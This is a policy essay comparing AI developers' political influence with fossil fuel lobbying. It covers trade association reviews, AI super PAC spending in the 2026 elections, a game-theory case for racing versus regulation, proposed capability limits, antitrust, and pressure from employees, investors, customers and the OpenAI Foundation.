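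OpenAI's record in the United States fits badly with the idea that AI companies use warnings of catastrophe as a distraction. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that a company using this tactic should have welcomed. The leading companies also talked less about danger in early 2025, when they were asking Washington for lighter regulation. If the warnings were a lobbying tool, they would have been most useful then.

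Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. In their survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, such reading made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

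Their experiments tested members of the public, and legislators may have less attention to give. Even so, state officials have recently addressed both kinds of harm together. Bernard and Hendrix found that the October complaints covered suicide, children's data and rogue agents, and Iowa added a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a companion chatbot law that requires protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts.

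## When a few companies make up the industry

An industry with few companies should be easier to campaign against because there are fewer to persuade. But the argument against transferring the climate remedies is that if every company that trains leading AI models is rich enough to lobby in its own name, reforming its trade associations will not change much. Both points can be true, and their relative weight depends on exactly what is concentrated.

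### Production, political money and blocking power

Production is concentrated when a few companies make most of what an industry sells. The best figures for fossil fuels come from Carbon Majors, an InfluenceMap database that uses each producer's output of oil, gas, coal and cement to calculate the emissions from making it and from customers burning it. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 32 companies accounted for half the total in 2024, down from 36 in 2023. The total covers carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, according to Climate Attribution's *Carbon Majors* (2026), so it leaves out farming and deforestation. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* traces more than 70% of these emissions since 1751 to 78 producers.

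AI has no natural unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon. Revenue, users and the computing power used in training would each rank the developers differently. The eight developers compared earlier probably account for most of the frontier on any of these measures, so the raw comparison is 32 companies to eight.

Much of that contrast disappears once state-owned producers are excluded, since a shareholder campaign could not outvote a government that owns a coal company. *32 fossil fuel companies responsible for half of global co2 emissions* describes the 32 as mostly state-owned, so investors own at most 15 of them. Excluding the two Chinese developers as well leaves a comparison between at most 15 fossil fuel producers and six American AI developers.

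Companies outside the two industries also lobby on the same laws. Climate Action 100+ presses 164 companies because carmakers, airlines and supermarkets have views on climate policy too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* quotes one lobbyist as saying, "Every client has AI embedded now." It reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from work on AI in 2025, from clients that included record labels and academic publishers.

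Political spending needs separate treatment because a company's share of donations need not match its share of the market. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor nonprofits before the 2026 elections. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with the Brockmans, gave $75 million of that, or roughly 40%, so AI's political money seems unusually concentrated. Leippold and colleagues put the US oil and gas industry's lobbying against climate policy at about $262 million over 25 years, but the two sums are only loosely comparable because election donations and lobbying fees buy different things.

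Blocking power is concentrated when opposition from a few companies is enough to stop a law. This measure matters most to anyone trying to pass a law, and it is the hardest to estimate, because companies have no votes in a legislature and market share is a poor guide to which of them legislators will listen to. The Waxman-Markey climate bill failed even though BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips had joined a corporate coalition that called for a cap on emissions. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, an AI bill that one leading developer, Anthropic, endorsed and several technology associations opposed. Neither case suggests that AI developers can block laws more easily than oil companies could.

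### Olson's account of small groups

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organize more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion and a campaign to defeat it would cost $50 million. In an industry of 100 equal companies, each would save $10 million if the campaign succeeded, so none would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. In an industry of five, each would save $200 million, so any one of them could fund the campaign and still come out $150 million ahead.

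More generally, if *V* is what the whole group gains and *s* is one member's share of it, that member will act alone when

*s* × *V* > cost of acting

Large groups can still organize, but Olson thought they usually need to offer members something that outsiders can't have, such as insurance, training or market data. Trade associations with hundreds of members fit this description. They were a useful target for climate campaigners because many companies relied on them for lobbying that no single member would have paid for. An AI developer with $200 million at stake has less need for a trade association. In Olson's account, the general public is the hardest group to organize, because each person's share of the benefit from a safety law is far too small to justify hiring a lobbyist.

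For campaigners, the clearest advantage of a small industry is that it takes little effort to cover. A pension fund could write to the boards of all six American developers in an afternoon, and journalists notice when one of them changes its position. But campaigners have little leverage over the few people who make the decisions, because founders outvote everyone else at four of the six and OpenAI's directors answer to a foundation.

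The companies gain more from being few in number. A few executives can agree on a common position in a phone call, and any company can lobby alone if the others disagree.

Olson's account assumes that the members want the same thing, but AI developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic funds a group that wants stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president has funded one that wants light rules. Each can afford its own campaign, so concentration has made the industry's disagreement more prominent. A divided industry is probably easier to regulate than a united one, which weakens the argument from concentration.

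### How a trade association review works

In a trade association review, a company first lists each group it pays and the amount, preferably with the share of its dues that goes to lobbying. This costs almost nothing, and large publicly traded companies already do some of it. Alphabet and Microsoft, for example, publish the names of trade groups they support.

The company then compares each group's positions with its own, which must be specific enough for a group to contradict. "We support mandatory testing before release" is specific enough, but "we support sensible regulation" is consistent with nearly anything an association might do.

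When the association's position conflicts with the company's own, the company tries to get the association to change. It may have a seat on the board or a policy committee, and it can ask the group to drop the position, stay neutral or at least record that members disagree. In a serious review, the company sets a deadline, and if the association hasn't acted by then, the company leaves and says why.

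Few companies go as far as leaving their trade association. Leaving means giving up the services that Olson described and a say in the group's future positions. Companies that stay can always claim to be changing the association from within, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

In January 2021 the French oil company Total, now TotalEnergies, became the first of the large international oil companies to quit the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas association. Total had reviewed the API's positions and objected to its support for weakening methane rules and its opposition to subsidies for electric vehicles. It also disagreed with the API on carbon pricing and complained that the association had backed candidates who opposed the Paris Agreement.

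Two months later the API endorsed a price on carbon, but Total's departure may not have been the reason. President Biden had taken office five days after Total's announcement, and oil lobbyists were adjusting to a government that planned to regulate. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and BP all stayed in the association, and the API later opposed the charge on methane emissions that Congress passed in 2022.

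The association may also have given up little by taking the new position. In the recording that Leippold and colleagues recount, made later in 2021, the ExxonMobil lobbyist called his company's support for a carbon tax a talking point because he expected no such tax to pass. An association can satisfy a departing member by endorsing a policy that is unlikely to pass while still fighting the ones that might. A review of official positions alone would count the endorsement as progress.

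### The associations that AI developers belong to

AI developers do have trade associations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum works on safety research and shared practices, and said at its launch that it would not lobby. The lobbying happens in broader technology groups:

- TechNet, which has counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among its members, opposed California's SB 1047 and objected to SB 53.
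- The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, urged California's governor to veto SB 1047.
- The Chamber of Progress, which Google helps to fund, opposed both bills.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but belongs to TechNet, which is the sort of conflict a review is meant to find. No frontier AI developer appears to have published a review of its associations' positions on AI law, or to have left a group over one of those positions. This may be because hardly anyone has asked them to, which is a simpler explanation than the remedy not working on AI developers. Investors spent years requesting climate reviews before companies published them routinely.

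Reviews of AI developers would also lack an outside standard like the Paris goal, which climate reviews can use. They could compare a trade group's lobbying only with the developer's own policy position. In 2024 OpenAI and TechNet both opposed SB 1047, so a review would have found them aligned and missed the gap between OpenAI's lobbying and its warnings. Reviews would therefore be most useful at developers that already support regulation.

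So the remedy is available but limited. Even if Anthropic persuaded TechNet to endorse every AI safety bill, Google and Meta could still oppose those bills through their own lobbyists.

### How super PACs get around the remedy

Wealthy companies and their executives can also influence legislators through super PACs, without going through an association. Super PACs must name their donors, but a "social welfare" nonprofit does not have to. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) explains that such a nonprofit can pass money on to a super PAC, so that the public sees only the nonprofit's name.

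Three sets of committees spent most of the AI industry's election money in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) is the main account of the results and draws on campaign filings and reporting by *Fortune* and *WIRED*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses federal records up to the last week before the vote. The best figure for Meta is the $65 million it planned to spend on state elections, according to a February 2026 report in *The New York Times*.

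| Committees | Main donors | Money | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million | More than $125 million raised, by Hillier's account; just over $20 million left in November | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First and its nonprofit, Public First Action | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | About $15 million spent on a single primary | Stronger safeguards |
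| Meta's committees, including one for California | Meta itself | $65 million planned | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |

Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift on elections, according to Sledge. The gift can still free up money for elections, because a nonprofit that no longer needs other donors to pay for its advertising and research can encourage them to give to the super PACs instead.

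Super PACs get around each stage of a trade association review. A company lists the groups it funds, but OpenAI could truthfully leave Leading the Future off its list because the Brockmans gave their own money. *Transformer* found that the affiliate's funding is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept's analysis, reports that more than $30 million of the network's spending went through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

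Comparing positions is no easier, because a super PAC supports candidates, who hold views on hundreds of subjects, and its advertisements need not mention AI. A company also cannot press for changes at a group that it says it does not direct. And an executive who stops giving is not leaving an organization. Brockman came closest to an exit in the autumn, when he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, having already given the first. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the matter "so much of a distraction".

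Meta's committees are a partial exception. Meta funded them itself, so its shareholders can ask about the spending as they would about trade association dues, though the founder can outvote them.

It is unclear what the spending achieved. According to the count Stan cites, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The most expensive was the June primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated the candidate it opposed, but the winner did not clearly disagree with him. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

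Both networks then became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest contests also lost. White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. A high success rate therefore reflects which candidates they chose more than what their money achieved. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

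Still, a super PAC can influence legislators without winning many elections. The model for these groups, the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, built up a large fund and used it to punish a few opponents, hoping to deter others. A state legislator who watched Bores face $8.1 million in hostile spending may be less willing to sponsor a safety bill. Win-loss records would not show that effect, and nobody has measured it.

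### The argument that rivals would race ahead

Developers often say that if they were more careful, a less careful competitor would overtake them. This is easy to believe in an industry this small, because everyone can see who is ahead and customers can switch. But that does not settle whether competition excuses a company's lobbying.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below, in invented units, combine a company's profits with its own expected losses from a disaster.

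| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (8 against 6) or races (3 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position is right that slowing down alone would hurt it and would not stop its rival.

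Now suppose a legislature is considering a law that would make both companies slow down, and A must decide whether to support it. If the law passes, A and B each get 6 instead of 3. A does not have to trust B, because the law binds them both, and A can keep racing until it takes effect. If A's support raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, that support is worth 0.3 units to A, so A should support the law unless lobbying and political backlash would reduce its payoff by more than that.

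The excuse therefore covers a company that refuses to slow down alone, but not one that lobbies against a law that would apply to every company. A company that uses the excuse and also opposes such a law must think that the law is badly designed, that the danger is smaller than it has said, or that its own payoffs differ from those in the table.

They may well differ. If A has a large lead, it might get 7 when both race, compared with 6 under the law. It would then oppose the law because it expects to win. A leader can also have selfish reasons to support a limit that keeps the companies in their present order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes roughly this point about Anthropic, which was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably, which is some evidence that the proposal was not simply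 a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

Foreign rivals make the excuse stronger. Suppose an American law slows A and B but not a Chinese competitor. If that competitor races ahead, A gets only 2, which is worse than the 3 it gets when everyone races. If the competitor also slows down, or is too far behind to catch up, A gets 6 as before. Let *p* be the probability of this better outcome. A should support the law when

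6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3

that is, when *p* is above one-quarter. If losing to the foreign rival would be a disaster for A, worth 0 instead of 2, *p* must exceed one-half. So a company can reasonably oppose a domestic speed limit if it thinks foreign developers are close behind and will never agree to one.

Climate policy met the same objection in 1997, when the US Senate voted against any treaty that exempted developing countries. The European Union has responded by charging importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. An AI law could likewise cover every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, though it would not restrain a foreign army or a laboratory with no customers there. How strong the objection is also depends on what the law requires. Safety tests that delay a release by a few weeks give foreign rivals much less opportunity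 than a cap on capability does.

Amodei (2026) accepts part of the objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei still proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He would combine the legislation with export controls, which raise *p* by keeping Chinese developers behind, and talks with China, which raise *p* by making an agreement more likely.

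### OpenAI and Anthropic on capability limits

A few companies could also try to escape the dilemma without a law by agreeing on limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on gradually rising limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

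Such a limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one earlier in November, based on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Perplexity tends to fall as developers build larger models and train them on more data, so it is a fair guide to a model's raw ability.

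Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it is easy to game and ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In that stage, developers reward a model for good results, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at its perplexity limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning and continue to improve its models.

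The payoff example shows why this technical objection matters. A voluntary limit leaves the payoffs unchanged, so each company still gains by breaking it. What can hold the deal together is the prospect of losing later cooperation. Suppose a company that secretly races gets 8 for one year, after which its rival gives up on the deal and both get 3 a year from then on. Keeping the deal pays 6 every year. If the company values each year's payoff at *δ* times the previous year's, it keeps the deal when

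6 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 8 + 3*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.4. If poor measurement lets the cheating go unnoticed for two years instead of one, the company collects 8 twice, and the threshold rises to about 0.63. Companies must therefore be more patient for a limit to hold when it is easier to game.

AI companies may not be patient. A company that believes the next year will decide the race has a *δ* close to zero, so threats about later years will not restrain it. But six companies can watch one another far more closely than 164 could. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's first essay (2026), proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, mainly so that others could verify its promises. Anthropic has since let such evaluators in, and according to Amodei, a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. A small industry makes this kind of checking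 practical, an advantage of concentration that the climate comparison tends to obscure.

### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product's quality could easily look like one. The subscribers who sued four developers in September accuse them of making such an agreement. Pachocki's version may be safer because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually, and the law allows companies to reach the same decision separately. But a court can infer an agreement from private contacts followed by matching behaviour, and some developers have been in contact. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns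 Mount*.

Amodei conceded in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt AI companies that share information about threats. As described, the exemption would not cover an agreement to slow down.

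Some critics distrust any exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to improve their products could also discuss prices. Having a government official in the room and keeping a public record of the talks would reduce that risk but not remove it.

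The antitrust problem is also narrower than the developers' complaints suggest, because competitors may still lobby together for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly send Congress the text of a capability limit without waiting for an exemption.

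## Pressure on private companies from employees, customers, investors and trustees

OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully ask Congress for a limit on AI capabilities, but outside shareholders can't make them do it. They might yield to pressure from the scarce researchers, customers, lenders and suppliers of computing power they depend on, or from the few trustees and officials who have a formal right to intervene. Climate campaigners have tried to influence companies without public shareholders, mostly with poor results.

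### Koch Industries and private oil producers

Koch Industries refines oil, makes chemicals and paper, and belongs mostly to the Koch family. UnKoch My Campus (2021), which campaigns against the family's influence on universities, describes it as the second-largest privately held company in America. According to Greenpeace's *Koch Industries* (2010), most Americans had never heard of the company because it sold no shares on the stock market, put its name on no consumer products and had few of a listed company's disclosure duties. Investors therefore could not file a resolution. Consumers could in principle boycott Brawny paper towels and Dixie cups, whose maker Koch had owned since 2005, but they first had to find out that Koch was behind them.

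Campaigners relied on exposure instead. US foundations must publish their tax returns, so outsiders can trace their grants. Greenpeace found that Koch foundations gave $24.8 million between 2005 and 2008 to groups it called climate deniers, nearly three times as much as ExxonMobil gave (Common Dreams, 2010). It demanded that Koch drop its campaign against climate action. Greenpeace's *Koch Industries* (2015, since updated) puts the total at $145.6 million to 90 groups between 1997 and 2018.

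Koch had little reason to respond. The company declined to comment when the Center for Public Integrity asked about its lobbying in about a dozen emails and calls over two weeks. Students had more success with George Mason University, a public university in Virginia that received Koch money. In 2018 it released agreements that had given the Charles Koch Foundation a say in choosing some professors. But Grist and VTDigger's *How a Koch-funded campaign is trying to reverse climate action in Vermont* describes Americans for Prosperity, which Charles and David Koch founded, as still fighting state climate policies after about two decades.

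In 2008, after years of complaints from scientists and shareholders, the publicly listed ExxonMobil said it would stop funding several groups whose position on climate change might divert attention from the need for clean energy. Koch Industries, which is privately held, apparently conceded nothing. The comparison is useful, but two companies are too few to show that ownership explains the difference, and the Kochs are committed libertarians who might have ignored shareholders too.

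Pressure on listed companies can also increase private ownership, if they respond by selling their dirtiest assets. *Transferred Emissions*, a study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), examined sales of oil and gas fields from 2017 to 2021. It counted 886 deals that moved assets from listed to private owners and 541 that moved them the other way. The share of deals that moved assets away from companies with environmental commitments rose from 10% in 2018 to 15% in 2021. The study classified every company by its commitments in early 2022, so the increase can't simply reflect more companies making pledges, but some of the sellers may have had no pledge when they sold.

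These figures count deals rather than barrels because price data were patchy. They also don't show that pressure from investors caused the sales. Companies also sell fields to repay debt, pay dividends or concentrate on one region, and according to Columbia Law School, emissions goals alone are unlikely to motivate deals worth billions. But Shell called asset sales a key part of its plan to reach net zero. At least one sale made matters worse. Gizmodo quotes Baxter as saying that flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, almost immediately quadrupled after Shell, Total and Eni sold their interests in a Nigerian oil field to a company backed by private equity.

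InvestmentNews' *‘Net zero’ oil firms are selling their dirty assets to private market* (2022) points out that selling a field also ends the engagement, because an investor in the seller has no say over the buyer. Environmental Defense Fund's *First climate guidance developed for oil and gas merger and acquisition transactions* (2023) describes an attempt by EDF and the investor network Ceres to address this with guidance for these deals. Sellers can require buyers to keep environmental promises, and banks can put the same terms in their loans, but both must be willing to risk losing the deal.

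In 2026 AI companies moved from private ownership to the stock market. A developer under pressure could still leave a contested project to a private partner, but private ownership would protect an AI company less than it protected Koch. Koch could fund its growth from profits, and its customers rarely knew its name. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of outside funding, employs people whom rivals want to hire, and sells a product that hundreds of millions of people know by name.

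### Private investors and their contracts

A private investor can negotiate for things that a small public shareholder never gets, such as regular financial information, a board seat or a veto over a sale of the company. The investor could also ask for a record of the company's lobbying. The best time to ask is before investing, when the company still wants the money. But an investor who makes difficult demands may lose their place in the deal to someone who makes none, and this risk is greatest at the most sought-after companies.

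OpenAI's investors have one formal power over its board, which is to remove directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan to drop nonprofit control, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can do this. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint replacements.

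The foundation held 26% of the common equity after the restructuring of October 2025. If votes are proportional to equity and the foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares must agree to reach the required two-thirds. Microsoft held roughly 27% at the time, so the other shareholders could not have removed a director if both it and the foundation objected. The coalition worries that investors will use this power to remove directors who care too much about the mission. The power is poorly suited to making the company lobby for stricter rules.

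Investors may not want stricter rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of Leading the Future, has invested in OpenAI and has long argued against state AI laws. According to Transformer, another group the firm backs opposed both Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI came to support. OpenAI therefore moved toward stricter regulation than one of its investors wanted. Outsiders can't tell what other investors have asked for, because private conversations leave no public record comparable to a shareholder vote.

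### Listed partners, lenders and suppliers

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia have all invested in private or founder-controlled developers, and they have shareholders of their own. A pension fund that can't file a proposal at OpenAI could file one at Microsoft, asking how the company uses its stake and contracts to make sure OpenAI's lobbying fits Microsoft's own policy positions. Microsoft is the best target because outside shareholders can win a vote there.

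Even a successful shareholder vote at Microsoft would only persuade the company to ask OpenAI to change its lobbying. A rule that slowed OpenAI's growth would hurt Microsoft by reducing the value of its OpenAI shares and its sales of computing power to OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet have the same two interests in Anthropic, where their shares normally carry no votes. Alphabet also competes with Anthropic, so it could attract an antitrust complaint if it tried to direct Anthropic's political positions.

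Lenders have a better reason to be cautious, because they get the same repayment whether the borrower triples in value or just survives. Suppose a developer owes $10.6 billion on a loan and has a 10% chance of a disaster that would leave the lender with nothing. A safety law would halve that chance but cut the value of the shareholders' stake, if the company survives, from $100 billion to $60 billion. The lender's expected repayment rises from $9.54 billion to $10.07 billion, while the expected value of the shareholders' stake falls from $90 billion to $57 billion. On these invented figures, the lender should support the law and the shareholders should oppose it.

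A lender could act on this through a covenant, a binding promise in the loan agreement. Most covenants concern debts and profits, but one could require the developer to disclose its lobbying or to stay neutral on safety-testing bills. The lender would risk losing the loan to a less demanding bank. It would also have reason to be wary of a strict limit on capability, because a developer that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing may default if its revenue stops growing. Lenders therefore seem more likely to support testing requirements than capability limits.

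Chip and cloud suppliers have more immediate leverage when computing power is scarce, since a developer without it can't train its next model. But a limit on AI capabilities would probably reduce the suppliers' sales, so campaigners might well dislike the result if Nvidia used its leverage to influence a customer's lobbying.

### Employees

Employees can embarrass a company, refuse work or leave, and a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. However, they were defending their chief executive, and a sale of employee shares was at stake.

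Equity gives staff influence, but they can lose money by using it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Rival employers can compensate a star researcher for the unvested stock lost by leaving, but not an ordinary member of the policy team, who may know much more about the lobbying.

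In 2019 Amazon employees planned a walkout to demand, among other things, that the company stop funding politicians and lobbyists who denied climate change. The day before the walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. Jeff Bezos promised only to take a hard look at the company's political spending. As with the investors' remedies, the company made concessions on its operations sooner than on its political spending. The following year Amazon fired two of the organizers, and it later settled a complaint that the dismissals were illegal.

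In the clearest AI case, OpenAI staff objected in 2026 to Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future and to some of the company's own policy positions, and they pressed its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting in May. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a response to employees on 1 June. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published that day, stated that no outside political group represented the company, that OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that it would be transparent if that changed.

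Ten days later, Brockman ruled out a second gift for now in a message to staff, but the message became public only on 30 September. According to Stan, the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

The staff's role is less certain than Lovely's headline suggests. In February, Leading the Future said the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It hadn't arrived by the May meeting, so Brockman may already have had doubts. But his message said he felt terrible about the effect on colleagues, which is fairly direct evidence that they mattered to him. Staff probably helped stop a payment that was already late. They didn't recover the money he had already given, and in September, as Stan observed, Leading the Future was still trying to override state AI laws.

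OpenAI's switch between the two Illinois bills is a better test because it concerns the company's own lobbying. OpenAI made a substantial commitment when it dropped the liability shield, SB 3444, and backed SB 315 after employees objected. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois was the first of the three states with frontier AI safety laws to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

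But experts had told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. OpenAI may have dropped its support because it expected the bill to fail, and the staff's complaints may have made that decision easier. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what Lehane's team thought of the bill's chances before employees complained. Even so, this is the strongest known case of internal pressure preceding a real change in a developer's lobbying. No shareholder proposal at an AI developer has had a comparable result.

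Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to the Guardrails Alliance. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, plus at least $228,000 to candidates and a different super PAC. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was more than 100 times the seven employees' combined donations to the Guardrails Alliance.

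The donations probably mattered more as a signal, since legislators may listen to safety researchers who pay to contradict their company's president. One researcher told Transformer that staff could now also show congressional aides OpenAI's June statement. The statement set a standard that advocacy groups should not disguise paid campaigns as grassroots ones. Within days, Leading the Future's affiliate admitted that a vendor had run anonymous accounts on X. OpenAI had no stated way to enforce its standard on a group it said it didn't direct.

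OpenAI's board would also struggle to restrain Brockman formally, because California law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. The same law protects the researchers who funded the other side. Boards should still consider the reputational damage from executives' personal donations, Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn.

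The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who leave an organization weaken the complaints of those who stay. If OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers resign over its lobbying, Lehane will face less opposition inside the company. But people who leave can also gain influence by founding a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and their company now funds lobbying for stronger safeguards. That has probably changed the politics of AI more than any internal protest, although few departing employees can start a rival worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

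Protest didn't make OpenAI less active in politics either. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company enlarged its policy team in September as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the country. Employees will still have to ask the company what its new lobbyists are doing.

### Customers

Boycotting ChatGPT is easier than boycotting Koch, because consumers can readily identify the product and subscribers can cancel in a minute. A campaign called QuitGPT has urged people to boycott it, mainly because of the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder’s shocking donation* relays a report that growing numbers of users were cancelling their $20-a-month subscriptions. Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to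 Trump?* (2026) cites the campaign's own count of 700,000 pledges by November.

If all of those people had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year. That is more than six times the donation they objected to, but less than 2% of even OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which exceeded $10 billion. The true loss must be smaller, since many people use ChatGPT for free and some who pledged to cancel may not have done so.

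The campaign also doesn't make clear what OpenAI should do about AI law, because most of the anger concerns Brockman's support for Trump. OpenAI can't win those customers back by endorsing an audit bill. In June Brockman cited the distraction for people at OpenAI rather than lost subscribers. The boycott may have added to staff embarrassment, but there is no good evidence that it changed the company's position on any AI law.

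Business customers could make more precise demands, such as disclosure of lobbying as a condition of a large contract. A bank that builds a service on a developer's model has a financial interest in liability law, because a statute that shields the developer may leave the bank with more of the loss. Switching to another model takes some engineering time, and the bank would need to find a developer whose lobbying was better. Contract negotiations are usually confidential, so a customer could have made such a demand without outsiders knowing.

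Governments are the most powerful customers but the least suitable for pressing developers about their lobbying. The US government's dispute with Anthropic, described earlier, showed how severely a government can punish a supplier. But the Supreme Court held in 1996 that governments generally may not end a contract in retaliation for a contractor's political speech. An agency that withheld work until a developer endorsed a bill would have the same legal problem. Employees may also side with their industry against a government customer. AIChief reports that technology workers urged the Pentagon to withdraw its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

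### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

Employees and customers have to persuade a company to act, while a few bodies can give it orders or choose the people who do. None of these bodies has an explicit mandate over lobbying.

| Body | Main formal power | Who can enforce its duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them; its safety committee can halt a release | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
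| Attorneys general | Can hold OpenAI to the commitments it made in 2025 | Courts, when an attorney general sues |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of Anthropic's directors | Anthropic and some large, long-term shareholders, under the terms it described in 2023 |

OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and they used the opportunity to secure commitments. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

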